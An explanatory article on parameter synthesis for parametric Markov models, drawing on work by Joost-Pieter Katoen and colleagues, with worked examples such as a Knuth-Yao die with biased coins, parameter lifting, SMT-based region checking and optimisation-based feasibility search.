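# Joost-Pieter Katoen on parameter synthesis for parametric Markov models

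## What is a parametric Markov model, and what can be asked of it?

A parametric Markov model describes a random system whose exact probabilities are unknown. Its probabilities are written as expressions over unknown parameters, such as x or 1−x, rather than as fixed numbers such as 0.01. Parameter synthesis means finding which parameter values make the system meet a given requirement. Joost-Pieter Katoen holds the chair for Software Modeling and Verification at RWTH Aachen University and a part-time professorship at the University of Twente. He has worked on parameter synthesis with Sebastian Junges, Nils Jansen, Christian Dehnert, Tim Quatmann and others. In *On Research with Joost-Pieter Katoen* (Kaminski, 2023), he says that he wrote his doctoral thesis on models of concurrency and that his interest then shifted to model checking, mostly of probabilistic models.

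### Markov chains, MDPs and their missing numbers

A Markov chain is a system that moves between states at random, each move having a fixed probability that depends only on the current state. Donald Knuth and Andrew Yao devised a well-known example, an algorithm that imitates a six-sided die by flipping a coin. After each flip, the algorithm moves to one of two states depending on the result, until it reaches one of six final states, one per face. The chain has 13 states, and with a fair coin it reaches each face with probability 1/6. Some flips must lead back to an earlier state, because the outcomes of a fixed number of fair flips never divide into six equal groups.

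Probabilistic model checking is the automatic analysis of such models. A model checker takes a chain and a specification, for instance that the die shows a two with probability at least 3/20. It computes the probability and compares it with the threshold. Most specifications here require the chain to reach a target state with probability at least, or at most, some threshold.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a Markov chain with choices. In each state a policy picks an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state. Sometimes the choices belong to an environment that nobody controls, and analysts then look for the most harmful policy. In *Probabilistic reachability for parametric Markov models*, Hahn, Hermanns and Zhang (2010) studied such a case, a protocol that sends a file in chunks over two lossy channels and allows a limited number of retransmissions per chunk. With 64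 chunks, a limit of four retransmissions, and channel reliabilities of 0.98 and 0.99, the probability that the sender never reports success is at most 1.5 in a million. Raising the limit to five lowers this bound to about 4.5 in a hundred million.

Engineers often don't know numbers like those two reliabilities. Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*, give further examples, including fault rates of components, reaction rates of molecules, and packet loss on a wireless channel whose condition changes. Early in a design, a part's failure rate may be unknown because nobody has chosen the manufacturer yet. In other cases the designer can choose the number and wants to find the best value, as with the probability that governs how long a network node waits before it tries to transmit again. Model checking results are rigorous, but only for the model that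 was checked, so if one of these numbers is a bad guess, the results describe a different system from the intended one.

### The parametric chain

A parametric Markov chain leaves such numbers unspecified. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) defines it as a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of real-valued parameters, and a function that assigns to each pair of states a polynomial over the parameters. The definition allows polynomials like x² + 2y, though most models need only x and 1−x. In a parametric MDP, each action has its own set of these polynomials.

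An instantiation gives every parameter a number, which turns the parametric chain into an ordinary one. One parametric chain therefore represents infinitely many ordinary chains. A region is a set of parameter values, usually a box with a lower and an upper bound for each parameter. Some regions make no sense. For example, a box in which x runs from 1/5 to 6/5 contains values that are not probabilities. Many of the methods also require that no value in the region makes a transition's probability zero, because that would remove the transition and change the chain's graph.

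For a running example, Jansen and colleagues take the Knuth-Yao die and give it two coins of unknown bias, which the algorithm flips in alternation. The first coin shows heads with probability x and the second with probability y, both strictly between 0 and 1. The probability of throwing a two is then

f(x, y) = x(1−x)(1−y) / (1−xy).

This gives 1/6 for two fair coins, as it should, and 1/10 for x = 2/5 and y = 7/10. A formula that gives the probability of reaching the target as a function of the parameters is called the chain's solution function.

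### Deriving a solution function

A smaller chain shows where the formula comes from. It has two ordinary states, 1 and 2, along with a target and a dead end. From state 1 it moves to state 2 with probability x and to the dead end with probability 1−x. From state 2 it moves back to state 1 with probability y and on to the target with probability 1−y. Write p1 and p2 for the probabilities of eventually reaching the target from states 1 and 2. Each is the average over the possible next states:

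p1 = x·p2

p2 = y·p1 + (1−y)

Inserting the second equation into the first gives p1 = xy·p1 + x(1−y). Collecting the terms with p1 on the left gives (1−xy)·p1 = x(1−y), and division yields

p1 = x(1−y) / (1−xy).

The denominator comes from the loop between the two states. The chain can go round the loop any number of times before it leaves, each round with probability xy, and the sum 1 + xy + (xy)² + … equals 1/(1−xy). If x and y were both 1, the chain would circle forever and never reach the target, and the formula would give 0/0. This is one reason for excluding the extreme values. The die contains the same loop. To throw a two, the chain has to leave the loop in the same way and then the first coin has to land tails once more, which gives the extra factor 1−x in f.

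A program can do this algebra directly on the graph by removing states one at a time. Suppose the chain can go from state s to state t either directly, with probability d, or through a state u. It moves from s to u with probability a, from u to t with probability b, and from u back to itself with probability c. Hahn and colleagues remove u and label the direct move from s to t with d + ab/(1−c). In the small chain, removing state 2 leaves state 1 with a loop of probability xy and a move to the target of probability x(1−y). Removing the loop then gives the same p1 as before.

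Solution functions can become very large. Jansen and colleagues describe a family of chains with n parameters and only n + 2 states whose solution function is the product of the factors 1−x₁ to 1−xₙ, which has 2ⁿ terms when multiplied out. In general, the computation needed to find a solution function grows exponentially with the number of parameters but only polynomially with the number of states, so a large chain with two parameters can be easier to solve than a small one with fifty.

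### The synthesis problems, answered on the die

Let the specification be that the die shows a two with probability at least 3/20.

Region verification means checking whether every parameter value in a region satisfies the specification. The region is accepting if all values satisfy it, rejecting if all violate it, and inconclusive if some satisfy it and others violate it. One example is the box in which x lies between 1/10 and 9/10 and y between 3/4 and 5/6. The function f falls as y grows, so its maximum over the box lies on the edge y = 3/4, where f simplifies to x(1−x)/(4−3x). The maximum is 1/9, at x = 2/3. This is below 3/20, so the box is rejecting.

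For almost fair coins, with x and y both between 9/20 and 11/20, the box is inconclusive. It contains the fair coins, where the probability is 1/6, but also the corner x = 9/20, y = 11/20, where the probability is about 0.148. Narrowing both ranges to between 0.48 and 0.52 makes the box accepting, since the lowest probability is then about 0.16.

The feasibility problem is to find a single value in the region that satisfies the specification. For the die, x = y = 1/2 is such a value. A specification is infeasible in a region exactly when every value there violates it, so a procedure that solves either of the two problems also solves the other for the negated specification.

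Optimal feasibility is the problem of finding the parameter values that make the probability as large (or as small) as possible, rather than any values that satisfy the requirement. If both coins may have any bias between 1/10 and 9/10, a two is most likely at y = 1/10 and x ≈ 0.513, with probability about 0.237. Over the whole parameter space, the probability has no maximum, because it approaches 1/4 as y approaches 0, but y = 0 is excluded.

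Exact partitioning divides a region into the values that satisfy the specification and those that violate it. For the die the border is the curve on which f equals 3/20. Solving for y shows that the specification holds when

y ≤ (20x − 20x² − 3) / (17x − 20x²)

and x lies between roughly 0.18 and 0.82. With a fair first coin, the second may show heads with probability up to 4/7. Few models are small enough for a border that fits on one line, and even this one is a curve that no finite set of boxes can reproduce.

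Approximate partitioning covers only a prescribed share of the region's volume with simple accepting and rejecting pieces, usually boxes, and leaves the rest undecided. Junges and colleagues show a partition that covers 95% of the die's parameter space with rectangles. The undecided remainder lies along the curve, where the rectangles would have to become ever smaller.

### Why a shared parameter is hard

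In an interval Markov chain, each transition probability may lie anywhere in an interval, independently of other states. Interval chains also model uncertainty and are far easier to analyse, but unlike parametric chains, they can't express that several transitions depend on the same unknown probability. Winkler (2019), in *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric MDPs*, gives the example of repeatedly flipping one coin whose probability of heads is somewhere between 0.49 and 0.51. An interval chain allows the coin's bias to change between flips, and Winkler calls such models "too pessimistic".

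In the die example, three states on the way to rolling a two flip the first coin. If each coin's probability of heads is between 9/20 and 11/20, the probability of a two is at most 0.181 when x has the same value in all three states. In the interval model, x can differ between states, so the first flip can favour heads and the last one tails, and the bound rises to 0.221. The requirement that a two come up with probability at most 1/5 therefore holds for every actual pair of coins in that range but fails in the interval model.

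The interval model lets each state take its own value, which makes the model pessimistic but also tractable. For a coin flip, an endpoint of the interval is always optimal, so finding the worst case amounts to finding a policy for an MDP, for which fast algorithms exist. A shared parameter, however, must have the same value wherever it appears. A larger x raises the probability of the first flip needed to reach a two but lowers that of the last, so the best x is a compromise that depends on how often the chain visits each state, which in turn depends on the other parameters. The best x can also lie well inside the range. In the rejecting box above, the maximum of 1/9 occurs at x = 2/3, while the four corners give at most 0.07, so checking only the corners would miss it.

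In general, feasibility is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many unknowns has a real root. In *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016), Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues use parameter lifting, which deliberately gives each state its own copy of a parameter and so loses some precision.

### Where the subject came from

In 2004, Daws presented the first method for computing solution functions. He treated the transition probabilities as letters of an alphabet, which turns the chain into a finite automaton. A standard algorithm then produces a regular expression that describes every route to the target, and evaluating this expression yields the solution function. Daws did not implement the method, and Hahn and colleagues found that a direct implementation would have had problems because the expressions become very long. For a model of a server that polls several workstations in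 turn, the expression had length 191 with four workstations and 32,011 with eight.

Their remedy was to skip the regular expression and compute with fractions of polynomials at every step, so that terms could cancel early. On the same server model, the resulting functions had 7 terms for four workstations and 15 for eight. Hahn and colleagues concede that the worst case is no better than before, but it arises essentially when every transition has its own parameter, which they regard as pathological. They built the method into a tool, PARAM. According to *PARAM*, the paper on version 1.0, the tool's appeal is that one computationally heavy analysis produces a formula, after which each new set of parameter values takes very little computation.

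Katoen had by then worked with Han and Mereacre on a related problem for continuous-time chains. They used a grid of sample points to approximate the set of parameter values that meet a time-bounded requirement. *Accelerating Parametric Probabilistic Verification*, by Jansen, Corzilius, Katoen and colleagues, presents a faster way to compute solution functions for discrete chains. The method splits the chain's graph into parts whose states can all reach one another and keeps the polynomials in factorised form. The tool PROPhESY, from the same Aachen group, followed in 2015.

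Jansen and colleagues recall that reviewers of their first paper on the topic called it "a fun problem" and thought it unlikely to bring "practical advancements". Algorithms at the time could handle only a few parameters. By 2022, they could handle models with millions of states and thousands of parameters for some of the questions above. Storm, a general-purpose probabilistic model checker, now has separate modes for region verification, partitioning and computing solution functions.

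## How can one prove that a requirement holds for every value in a region?

Testing individual parameter values can refute a requirement but can't prove that it holds throughout a region, because the region contains infinitely many values. Katoen and his co-authors have developed two proof methods. One computes the solution function and uses a solver to search it for a violation. The other bounds the probability over the whole region without computing the function.

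We can compare the two on a small chain. From state s0 it moves to s1 with probability x and to s2 with probability 1−x. From s1 it moves to s2 with probability y and to the target with probability 1−y. From s2 it moves to s1 with probability y and to a dead end with probability 1−y. The parameter x ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 and y from 0.4 to 0.7. The specification is that the chain reaches the target with probability at most 0.72.

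### Searching the formula for a counterexample

The tool PROPhESY, which Dehnert, Junges and colleagues, in *PROPhESY*, presented in 2015, starts with state elimination. Removing s2 gives s1 a loop of probability y², so the chain reaches the target from s1 with probability (1−y)/(1−y²). The factor 1−y cancels, which leaves 1/(1+y), and the whole solution function is

f(x, y) = (x + y − xy) / (1 + y).

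Cancelling is easy here but takes a lot of computation for large polynomials, so PROPhESY stores partial factorisations and reuses them. The order in which it removes states also affects the size of the intermediate formulas. Finding the best order is intractable, so PROPhESY uses heuristics.

The next step uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether polynomial inequalities over real numbers have a common solution. For the small chain, its input is the bounds on x and y and the negated specification, x + y − xy > 0.72(1 + y). A solution would be a counterexample, but none exists because the largest value of f in the region is 22/35, or about 0.629, at x = 0.8 and y = 0.4. The region is therefore accepting. Reversing the inequality in the negated specification would test whether the region is rejecting.

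Junges and colleagues explain that one can also skip the elimination and give the solver the chain's equations directly. This avoids a huge formula but adds an unknown for every state, and the equations multiply these unknowns by the parameters.

To partition a whole parameter space, PROPhESY repeats the check on many candidate regions. It first samples the solution function at a coarse set of points, then adds points between neighbouring samples where one satisfies the specification and the other violates it. It uses the samples to propose a region that looks accepting or rejecting, for example by growing a rectangle until it would include a sample of the other kind. The solver then either confirms the guess or returns a counterexample, which PROPhESY adds to the samples and uses in proposing the next region. On the file-transfer protocol described earlier, 80 rounds covered more than 97%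 of the parameter space.

Dehnert and colleagues compared their tool, PROPhESY, with PARAM and with PRISM, an established model checker that can compute solution functions. On the file-transfer model with 256 chunks, which has 20,744 states, PRISM took 1,242 seconds to build the model and compute the function, PARAM took 33 and PROPhESY took 10. On a model of redundant NAND gates with about 155,000 states, where the function gave an expected cost, PRISM exceeded the one-hour limit, PARAM took 2,033 seconds and PROPhESY took 12. The gap was much smaller on the crowds protocol, which hides a message's sender by passing the message through random participants. PROPhESY computed the function far faster than PARAM but built the model more slowly, and for 592,060 states the totals were 46 and 48 seconds. These times cover only the computation of the formula. Neither PARAM nor PRISM, as Dehnert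 and colleagues describe them, partitioned the parameter space.

The approach scales poorly with the number of parameters, because the solution function can grow exponentially and an SMT solver can take a very long time on even a moderately large one. The 2015 version of PROPhESY could partition spaces of at most two parameters, which was enough for all the benchmarks then in use.

### Parameter lifting

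Parameter lifting needs neither the solution function nor an SMT solver. Quatmann and colleagues took the initial idea for the method from work by Brim and others on continuous-time Markov chains in biochemistry.

As with the die, the shared parameter has opposite effects in two states. A low y helps the chain reach the target from s1, while a high y helps it avoid the dead end in s2. Lifting therefore replaces y with separate copies, y1 in s1 and y2 in s2, each of which can take any value between 0.4 and 0.7. The enlarged family still includes all the original chains, as the cases in which y1 = y2, so its highest probability is at least as high as the true maximum. If that probability stays below the threshold, the specification holds throughout the region.

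As in an interval chain, only the ends of each interval now matter. If y2 is fixed, the probability of reaching the target from s1 is

p1 = (1−y1) / (1−y1·y2),

in which both the numerator and the denominator are linear in y1. Such a fraction either rises or falls over the whole interval, so its maximum lies at an endpoint. The same argument works for any copy, because each occurs in only one state.

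Each state therefore needs just two actions, one for the lower bound and one for the upper, and the result is an ordinary MDP. In the example, the best policy uses x = 0.8 in s0, y = 0.4 in s1 and y = 0.7 in s2. The equations become

p1 = 0.4·p2 + 0.6

p2 = 0.7·p1

and give p1 = 5/6 and p2 = 7/12. From s0 the probability is 0.8 · 5/6 + 0.2 · 7/12 = 47/60, or about 0.783.

This is well above the true maximum of 0.629 and also above the threshold of 0.72, so lifting has not proved the specification. Lifting has not refuted the specification either, because the policy that minimises the probability gives a lower bound of about 0.192, and only a lower bound above 0.72 would show that the region is rejecting. One can't tell from this result alone whether the region contains a violation or the bound is just too loose.

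The remedy is to split the region and check the parts separately. If y is split at 0.55, the two copies can no longer drift as far apart:

| Range of y | y in s1 | y in s2 | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.783 |
| 0.4 to 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.700 |
| 0.55 to 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.7 | 0.688 |

The bounds for both halves are below 0.72, which proves the specification for the whole region. Splitting x would not have helped. Because x occurs in only one state, lifting loses no precision there, and the half that contains x = 0.8 would still have the bound 0.783.

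The method also partitions a parameter space into boxes. It starts with the whole space as one box, labels every box it can prove accepting or rejecting, splits the others, and stops once the labelled boxes cover a prescribed share of the space.

### When the bound is valid

The endpoint argument requires that no parameter in a transition is raised to a power above one. Products of different parameters, such as xy, are allowed, but x² is not. The region must be a box that includes its boundary, and every value in it must give valid probabilities without reducing any transition's probability to zero. For specifications about expected costs, the chain must also reach the target with probability one everywhere in the region. If those costs are attached to transitions, no parameter may occur in both a cost and a probability.

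These conditions make the method mathematically sound, but the implementation only approximates the probabilities. It solves the MDP by value iteration, which recomputes the probabilities until they barely change, here to a precision of one in a million. Quatmann and colleagues note that numerical instability is a known problem with such methods.

Lifting also works for parametric MDPs, for which they describe it as the first sound and practical method. The lifted model has two sources of choice, the original actions and the endpoints of the parameters. To prove that the probability stays below a threshold under every policy, one maximises it over both. To prove that some policy exceeds the threshold throughout the region, one treats the model as a two-player game in which one player picks actions to maximise the probability and the other picks endpoints to minimise it. This test is stricter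 than necessary because it requires a single policy that exceeds the threshold for all parameter values. The specification is violated throughout the region even if a different policy exceeds the threshold at each value.

### How lifting compares in practice

Quatmann and colleagues measured how long it took to label 95% of the parameter space, with a limit of one hour. They report PRISM's fastest correct result among 30 configurations. On a crowds model with 104,512 states, PRISM took 2,038 seconds and parameter lifting took 6. On nearly all the other models, PRISM produced no correct result within the hour. Its partitioning also relied on an unsound heuristic, and on several models the fastest configuration gave a wrong answer.

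The largest crowds model had 45 million states, and lifting finished it in 49 minutes. The program first merges states that behave alike, which left only 120 to analyze. The NAND models shrink much less. One with 865,592 states still had 673,115 after merging, and lifting took about 12 minutes on it without the merging step.

The number of parameters affects the running time more than the number of states does. For the file-transfer protocol with two parameters and 20,744 states, an expected-cost specification needed 195 boxes and 8 seconds. A version with only 1,304 states but four parameters needed 1.25 million boxes and at least 27 minutes. A single check is hardly slower with four parameters than with two, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

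Little of this splitting appears to come from the loose bounds. Quatmann and colleagues divided each space into 625 equal boxes, checked each once, and sampled the corners of those that lifting could not decide. For a four-parameter model of a semi-autonomous vehicle, lifting decided 59% of the boxes. Another 35% contained both satisfying and violating values, so no method could have labelled them as a whole. Loose bounds could account for only the remaining 5% or so, and this share was smaller in the other models they list in detail.

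They also ran the SMT-based method, which failed to reach 95% coverage within the hour on any of the benchmarks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the solver, because the test used simple rules for choosing candidate boxes and the solver often got stuck on particular ones. Dehnert and colleagues had chosen candidates more carefully and covered over 90% of the space within a minute on many benchmarks. The solver's answers are also exact, so it never needs to split a region just because a bound is loose, which helps when the solution function is small and the threshold is close to the true maximum. In *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025), however, Heck, Quatmann and colleagues regard lifting as currently the only viable way to verify regions for anything beyond toy examples.

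### Interval chains instead of MDPs

Heck and colleagues, including Katoen, removed most of the conditions on lifting by replacing the MDP with an interval Markov chain. For each transition, their method computes the lowest and highest probabilities in the region, then finds the lowest and highest probabilities of reaching the target in the resulting interval chain. This gives the same bound as before for transitions x and 1−x, but it also works for polynomials such as x(1−x), whose maximum lies in the middle of the interval.

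The region may include parameter values that don't define a Markov chain. The analysis ignores them, because an interval chain contains only combinations of transition probabilities that add up to one. Values that remove transitions need more care, because the chain may then be able to stay in a group of states forever, and the equations for the probabilities can have several solutions. To make the solution unique again, the method merges each such group into one state and adds a transition to a dead end, which represents never leaving the group.

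The change matters when one state has many parameters. Standard lifting needs an action for every combination of endpoints, so n parameters require 2ⁿ actions. In a test model whose first state had 23 successors, standard lifting took 126 seconds, and with 24 it ran out of memory. The generalised method handled up to 32 successors in under a second.

Parameters can now also be restricted to the values 0 and 1, so that one model can represent a family of designs. Heck and colleagues tested this on a power-management model with 16 of these parameters and two ordinary ones. Checking all 65,536 designs together took 0.62 seconds, compared with 699 seconds one by one, because a single interval chain often gave the answer for many designs.

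In 2026, other researchers extended this work to parametric Markov automata, which add random delays, and to certificates for parametric MDPs, which allow a separate check of the result.

### Merging steps to tighten the bound

Interval chains still treat the states as independent, so they don't tighten the bounds on their own. To tighten them, Heck and colleagues rewrite the chain before lifting it. They call this rewriting the big-step transformation.

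For example, suppose a chain has a single path to the target, with moves of probability x, 1−x and y. The probability of reaching the target is then x(1−x)y. In the region, x lies between 0.3 and 0.6 and y between 0.6 and 0.7. Lifting uses x = 0.6 for the first move and x = 0.3 for the second, which gives an upper bound of 0.6 · 0.7 · 0.7 = 0.294. The transformation merges these two moves into one with probability x(1−x), which ranges from 0.21 to 0.25 over the region. The new bound is 0.25 · 0.7 = 0.175, which is the true maximum. To prove a threshold of 0.2, the method must check at least six interval chains without the transformation, but only one with it.

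Merging only works along a path, so a second operation handles parameters on parallel branches. Suppose a commuter takes the bike with probability x and the bus otherwise. The bus is on time 40% of the time, and the bike is on time only when the wind is good, which is half the time. If the wind comes first in the model, lifting can put the commuter on the bus in good wind and on the bike in bad wind, which gives a lower bound of 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.2 for arriving on time. This bound is too low because x is the same in both kinds of wind. If the choice of transport comes first, the bike is on time with probability 0.5 and the bus with 0.4, and the bound rises to the correct value of 0.4.

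The transformation never changes the order of two different parameters along a path. Heck and colleagues give an example in which swapping them narrows the estimate from 0.22–0.66 to 0.33–0.55 on one region and widens it by the same amount on another. They prove that the transformation can't loosen the bound for any region when the order is preserved.

### What the transformation gains and costs

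In their experiments, Heck and colleagues took the best value that a gradient search had found in each region, set the threshold slightly beyond it, and tried to prove that no point in the region crosses that threshold. The margin ranged from 10% down to 0.001%, and smaller margins need tighter bounds.

The transformation helped most on a family of models called nrp. For one region of the five-parameter model, with a margin of 10%, lifting took 1,194,257 boxes and 74 seconds without the transformation, but one box and a fraction of a second with it. The version with 100 parameters also took one box and less than two seconds with the transformation, even at the smallest margin. Without it, lifting failed at that margin even with five parameters. On a refuelling model with 18 parameters, the transformation reduced one proof from 2.3 million boxes and 256 seconds to one box and 0.02 seconds.

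In one model of the NAND circuit, with a margin of 0.001%, the transformation cut the number of boxes from 97,753 to 57 and the time from 101 to 20 seconds. In a larger model of the circuit, on a different region and with a margin of 0.01%, it cut the boxes from 361 to 57, but the time rose from 6 seconds to 36 minutes. Merging many moves produces very large polynomials, in one case with 397 terms, and bounding these took far longer than checking a few hundred extra boxes would have. Heck and colleagues state that the number of boxes never grows, but their detailed results include a few small increases, for example from 15,697 to 15,817 on a grid model.

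Without the transformation, the generalised method took on average 1.46 times as long as standard lifting on models that both could handle, mainly because each round of value iteration is slower on an interval chain. Standard lifting is therefore still faster where its conditions hold and the transformation helps little.

Some models are hard to verify with or without the transformation. Herman's protocol, in which identical processes in a ring use coin flips to reach a stable state, has just one parameter in these tests. Yet one version with 40,690 states needed 19,239 boxes and 16 minutes at the smallest margin, and the transformation only reduced this to 7,965 boxes and 11 minutes. For a file-transfer model with four parameters and only a few hundred states, verification ran out of memory at that margin, with and without the transformation, although it took seconds at a margin of 1%. If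 the threshold equals the true optimum, the splitting may never end.

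## How can one find parameter values that meet a requirement?

The feasibility problem is to find one set of parameter values that meets a requirement. This is enough for a designer who can choose a system's probabilities, since the requirement need not hold throughout a region. In *Tweaking The Odds*, Katoen mentions two uses: repairing a model that violates its specification by changing some of its probabilities, and tuning randomised algorithms to recover from faults as fast as possible.

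### Why feasibility is hard

Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020) proved in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* that feasibility is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a real root. One direction of the proof is simple because a chain's equations and specification are already polynomial equations and inequalities.

The other half shows that a chain can encode any such polynomial problem. Jansen and colleagues illustrate this with the polynomial y − 2x²y. A chain can't have negative probabilities, but it can use 1−x and 1−y, which is enough to remove the minus sign from every term except a constant:

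y − 2x²y = 2(1−x)xy + 2(1−x)y + 2(1−y) + y − 2.

Suppose one wants to know whether this polynomial can be at least 1/2 when x and y lie between 0 and 1. Adding 2 to both sides of the inequality and dividing by 8 turns the coefficients into the probabilities 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, and the remaining 1/8 is the probability of going to a dead end. The chain first picks one of the four terms with these probabilities and then flips the coins that occur in it. It reaches the target with probability at least 5/16 exactly when the polynomial is at least 1/2.

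This chain has no loops, and its parametric transitions all have probability x or 1−x, so restricting the problem to simple chains doesn't make it easier. For strict thresholds ("more than" rather than "at least"), Junges and colleagues prove the weaker result that the problem is NP-hard for chains, so nobody knows a fast algorithm for it.

The difficulty comes from the number of parameters. Hutschenreiter and others showed that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for chains with a fixed number of parameters. One can first compute the solution function, which leaves an inequality containing only the parameters. For parametric MDPs with a fixed number of parameters, Junges and colleagues prove only that the problem is in NP, meaning that a solution has a short, quickly checkable proof. Even the result for chains helps little in practice when there are dozens of parameters.

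### Guessing and checking

One example is a chain with three states in a row. It moves from the first to the second with probability x, from the second to the third with probability 1−x, and from the third to the target with probability x. Every other move leads to a dead end. The chain reaches the target with probability x²(1−x), and the specification requires this probability to be at least 0.14.

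The guess x = 0.5 gives 0.125, which is too low, but x = 0.6 gives 0.144, which meets the requirement. Ordinary model checking confirms this regardless of how one found 0.6, so even a crude search method gives reliable answers when it succeeds.

Its failure to find suitable values does not prove that none exist. The highest possible probability is 4/27, or about 0.148, at x = 2/3, so a threshold of 0.15 is infeasible. Proving this requires a method that covers whole regions of parameter values, such as parameter lifting.

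One way to guess suitable parameter values is particle swarm optimisation, which Chen and others applied to this problem in 2013. A group of candidate points moves through the parameter space, each drawn towards the best points found so far. The method treats the model as a black box, so it can handle millions of states, but its performance drops sharply beyond about ten parameters.

Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Convex Optimization for Parameter Synthesis in MDPs*, measured this with a 20-minute limit. On the file-transfer protocol with two parameters and 20,999 states, the swarm took 2 seconds on average, which beat their own methods. On a maze with 590 parameters, it took 167 seconds to reduce the expected cost of reaching the goal to 14, and it never reached 10. Another method reached 5.3 in 7 seconds.

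### Where thousands of parameters come from

Most of the models with hundreds or thousands of parameters come from partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), where a policy can depend only on observations, which several states may share. For example, a robot may have to turn left, right and left again at three junctions, where any wrong turn ends the attempt. If the junctions look identical and the robot has no memory, it must turn left with the same probability x at each. It succeeds with probability x²(1−x), as in the example chain. The best such policy turns left with probability 2/3 and succeeds with probability 4/27.

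The same translation works for any POMDP. Each unknown action probability becomes a parameter, and states with the same observation share their parameters. Junges, Jansen, Katoen and others showed in 2018 that finding a memoryless policy that meets a reachability requirement is equivalent to feasibility in the resulting chain.

To give a policy memory, one pairs every state with every possible memory content and lets the policy choose the next content along with the action. With one bit of memory, the robot always succeeds if it turns left when the bit is 0, turns right when it is 1, and flips the bit after each turn. With k possible memory contents, the number of states grows in proportion to k and the number of parameters in proportion to k². If memory is unlimited, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a suitable policy exists, so practical methods fix the amount of memory in advance.

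### A series of linear programs

Cubuktepe and colleagues, including Katoen, treat feasibility as an optimisation problem. In the example chain, let p0, p1 and p2 be the probabilities of reaching the target from the three states. The task is to make p0 as large as possible, subject to

p0 ≤ x·p1

p1 ≤ (1−x)·p2

p2 ≤ x.

The problem is difficult because it contains products of two unknowns, which make it nonconvex. A search can therefore end at a local optimum, a point that is better than everything near it but not the best overall.

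The method replaces each product with a linear approximation around the current guess. At x = 0.5, the probabilities are p0 = 0.125, p1 = 0.25 and p2 = 0.5, and the first two constraints become

p0 ≤ 0.125 + 0.25(x − 0.5) + 0.5(p1 − 0.25)

p1 ≤ 0.25 − 0.5(x − 0.5) + 0.5(p2 − 0.5).

This is a linear program, and solvers can handle linear programs with many thousands of unknowns. If p2 = x, the second line reduces to p1 ≤ 0.25 and the first to p0 ≤ 0.125 + 0.25(x − 0.5).

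The linear approximation is accurate only near x = 0.5. Without further limits, the solver would raise x almost to 1, where the approximation gives a probability of 0.25 but the true value is close to zero. A trust region therefore keeps the new values within a certain factor of the old ones. With a factor of 1.2, x can rise to 0.6, where the linear program gives 0.15 and the true probability is 0.144.

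If the trust region instead capped x at 0.55, the predicted probability would be at most 0.1375, below the threshold of 0.14. The linear program would then have no solution, and the search could not continue. To avoid this, the method adds a penalty variable to each constraint, which permits violations but penalizes them heavily. The solver then returns the values with the smallest violation, here x = 0.55, and the search continues from there.

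After each linear program, a model checker computes the true probability for the new parameter values. If they meet the specification, the search stops. If they don't but still improve on the old values, the method accepts them, linearises around the newly computed probabilities and widens the trust region. Otherwise it returns to the old values and narrows the region.

This step guarantees that any solution is correct, and it also allows larger moves. Cubuktepe and colleagues compared their method with an existing one that also solves a sequence of approximations but doesn't include model checking. On a model of a drone that must avoid an intruder, with 1,053 parameters and a required probability of 0.95, the existing method took 2,212 rounds and 995 seconds, while theirs took 4 rounds and 3 seconds.

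The group had tried other approximations before. *Sequential Convex Programming for the Efficient Verification of Parametric MDPs* (2017) uses geometric programs, another class of problems that solvers handle well, and reports results for models with up to 100,000 states. A method from 2018 splits each product into a convex and a concave part and linearises only the concave part. The resulting constraints are stricter than the originals, so a solution without violations is always valid, but each round requires a quadratic program. On the maze, this method took 152 seconds to reach a cost of 5.3, which the linear programs reached in 7 seconds. On a larger drone model with 32,403 states and 12,286 parameters, only the linear programs found a policy that succeeds with probability 0.99, which took them 160 seconds.

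### The satellite example

In the paper's largest application, a satellite must complete an orbit without hitting other objects. It can follow any of 36 trajectories and switch between those that pass within 250 km of each other. A switch succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the satellite to a different nearby trajectory. In the basic model, each trajectory has 200 time steps and the satellite gets an observation only every ten steps.

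| Model | States | Parameters | Required probability | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 steps, no memory | 6,265 | 231 | 0.9 | 14 s |
| 200 steps, no memory | 6,265 | 231 | 0.95 | none found in 20 min |
| 200 steps, with memory | 31,325 | 2,555 | 0.995 | 239 s |
| 8,000 steps, no memory | 217,561 | 10,042 | 0.995 | 370 s |

The last model had 288,000 states before the program merged equivalent ones. None of the other methods met a threshold of 0.9 or more on any of these models. Jansen and colleagues summarise the runs as taking about 20 seconds for policies without memory and five minutes for policies with it, but on the 200-step model the policy without memory met only the weaker requirement.

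Memory also shortened the average trajectory from 402 steps to 215 and halved the effort spent on switching. The search found no memoryless policy that achieves 0.95, but one may still exist, since the search may have ended at a local optimum or needed more time.

### Following the gradient

A simpler approach is to compute how the probability changes with each parameter and move in the direction that improves it. Deriving the solution function and differentiating it would be too expensive. Heck, Spel and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Descent for Randomized Controllers under Partial Observability*, differentiate the chain's equations instead. For the example, where a prime marks the derivative with respect to x, this gives

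p0′ = p1 + x·p1′

p1′ = −p2 + (1−x)·p2′

p2′ = 1.

At x = 0.5, p2′ is 1, p1′ is 0 and p0′ is 0.25. These equations are linear once x has a value. The method solves one linear system for the probabilities and one more for each parameter. Each system has one equation per state of the chain.

Plain gradient descent decides how far to move by multiplying the gradient by a fixed learning rate, which Heck and colleagues set to 0.1. This would move x only from 0.5 to 0.525, where the probability is 0.131. They found that using only the gradient's sign often works better. The first step then takes x to 0.6, which meets the requirement. If the search reaches a local optimum that doesn't meet the requirement, it restarts from a random point.

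Heck and colleagues tested several variants on POMDPs and Bayesian networks, with a two-hour limit. The best variant combined the sign rule with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. When a step left the allowed range, it moved the parameter back to the boundary. Adaptive methods such as Adam, which are popular in machine learning, were usually slower. They give each parameter its own learning rate, which is less useful here because all the parameters occur about equally often.

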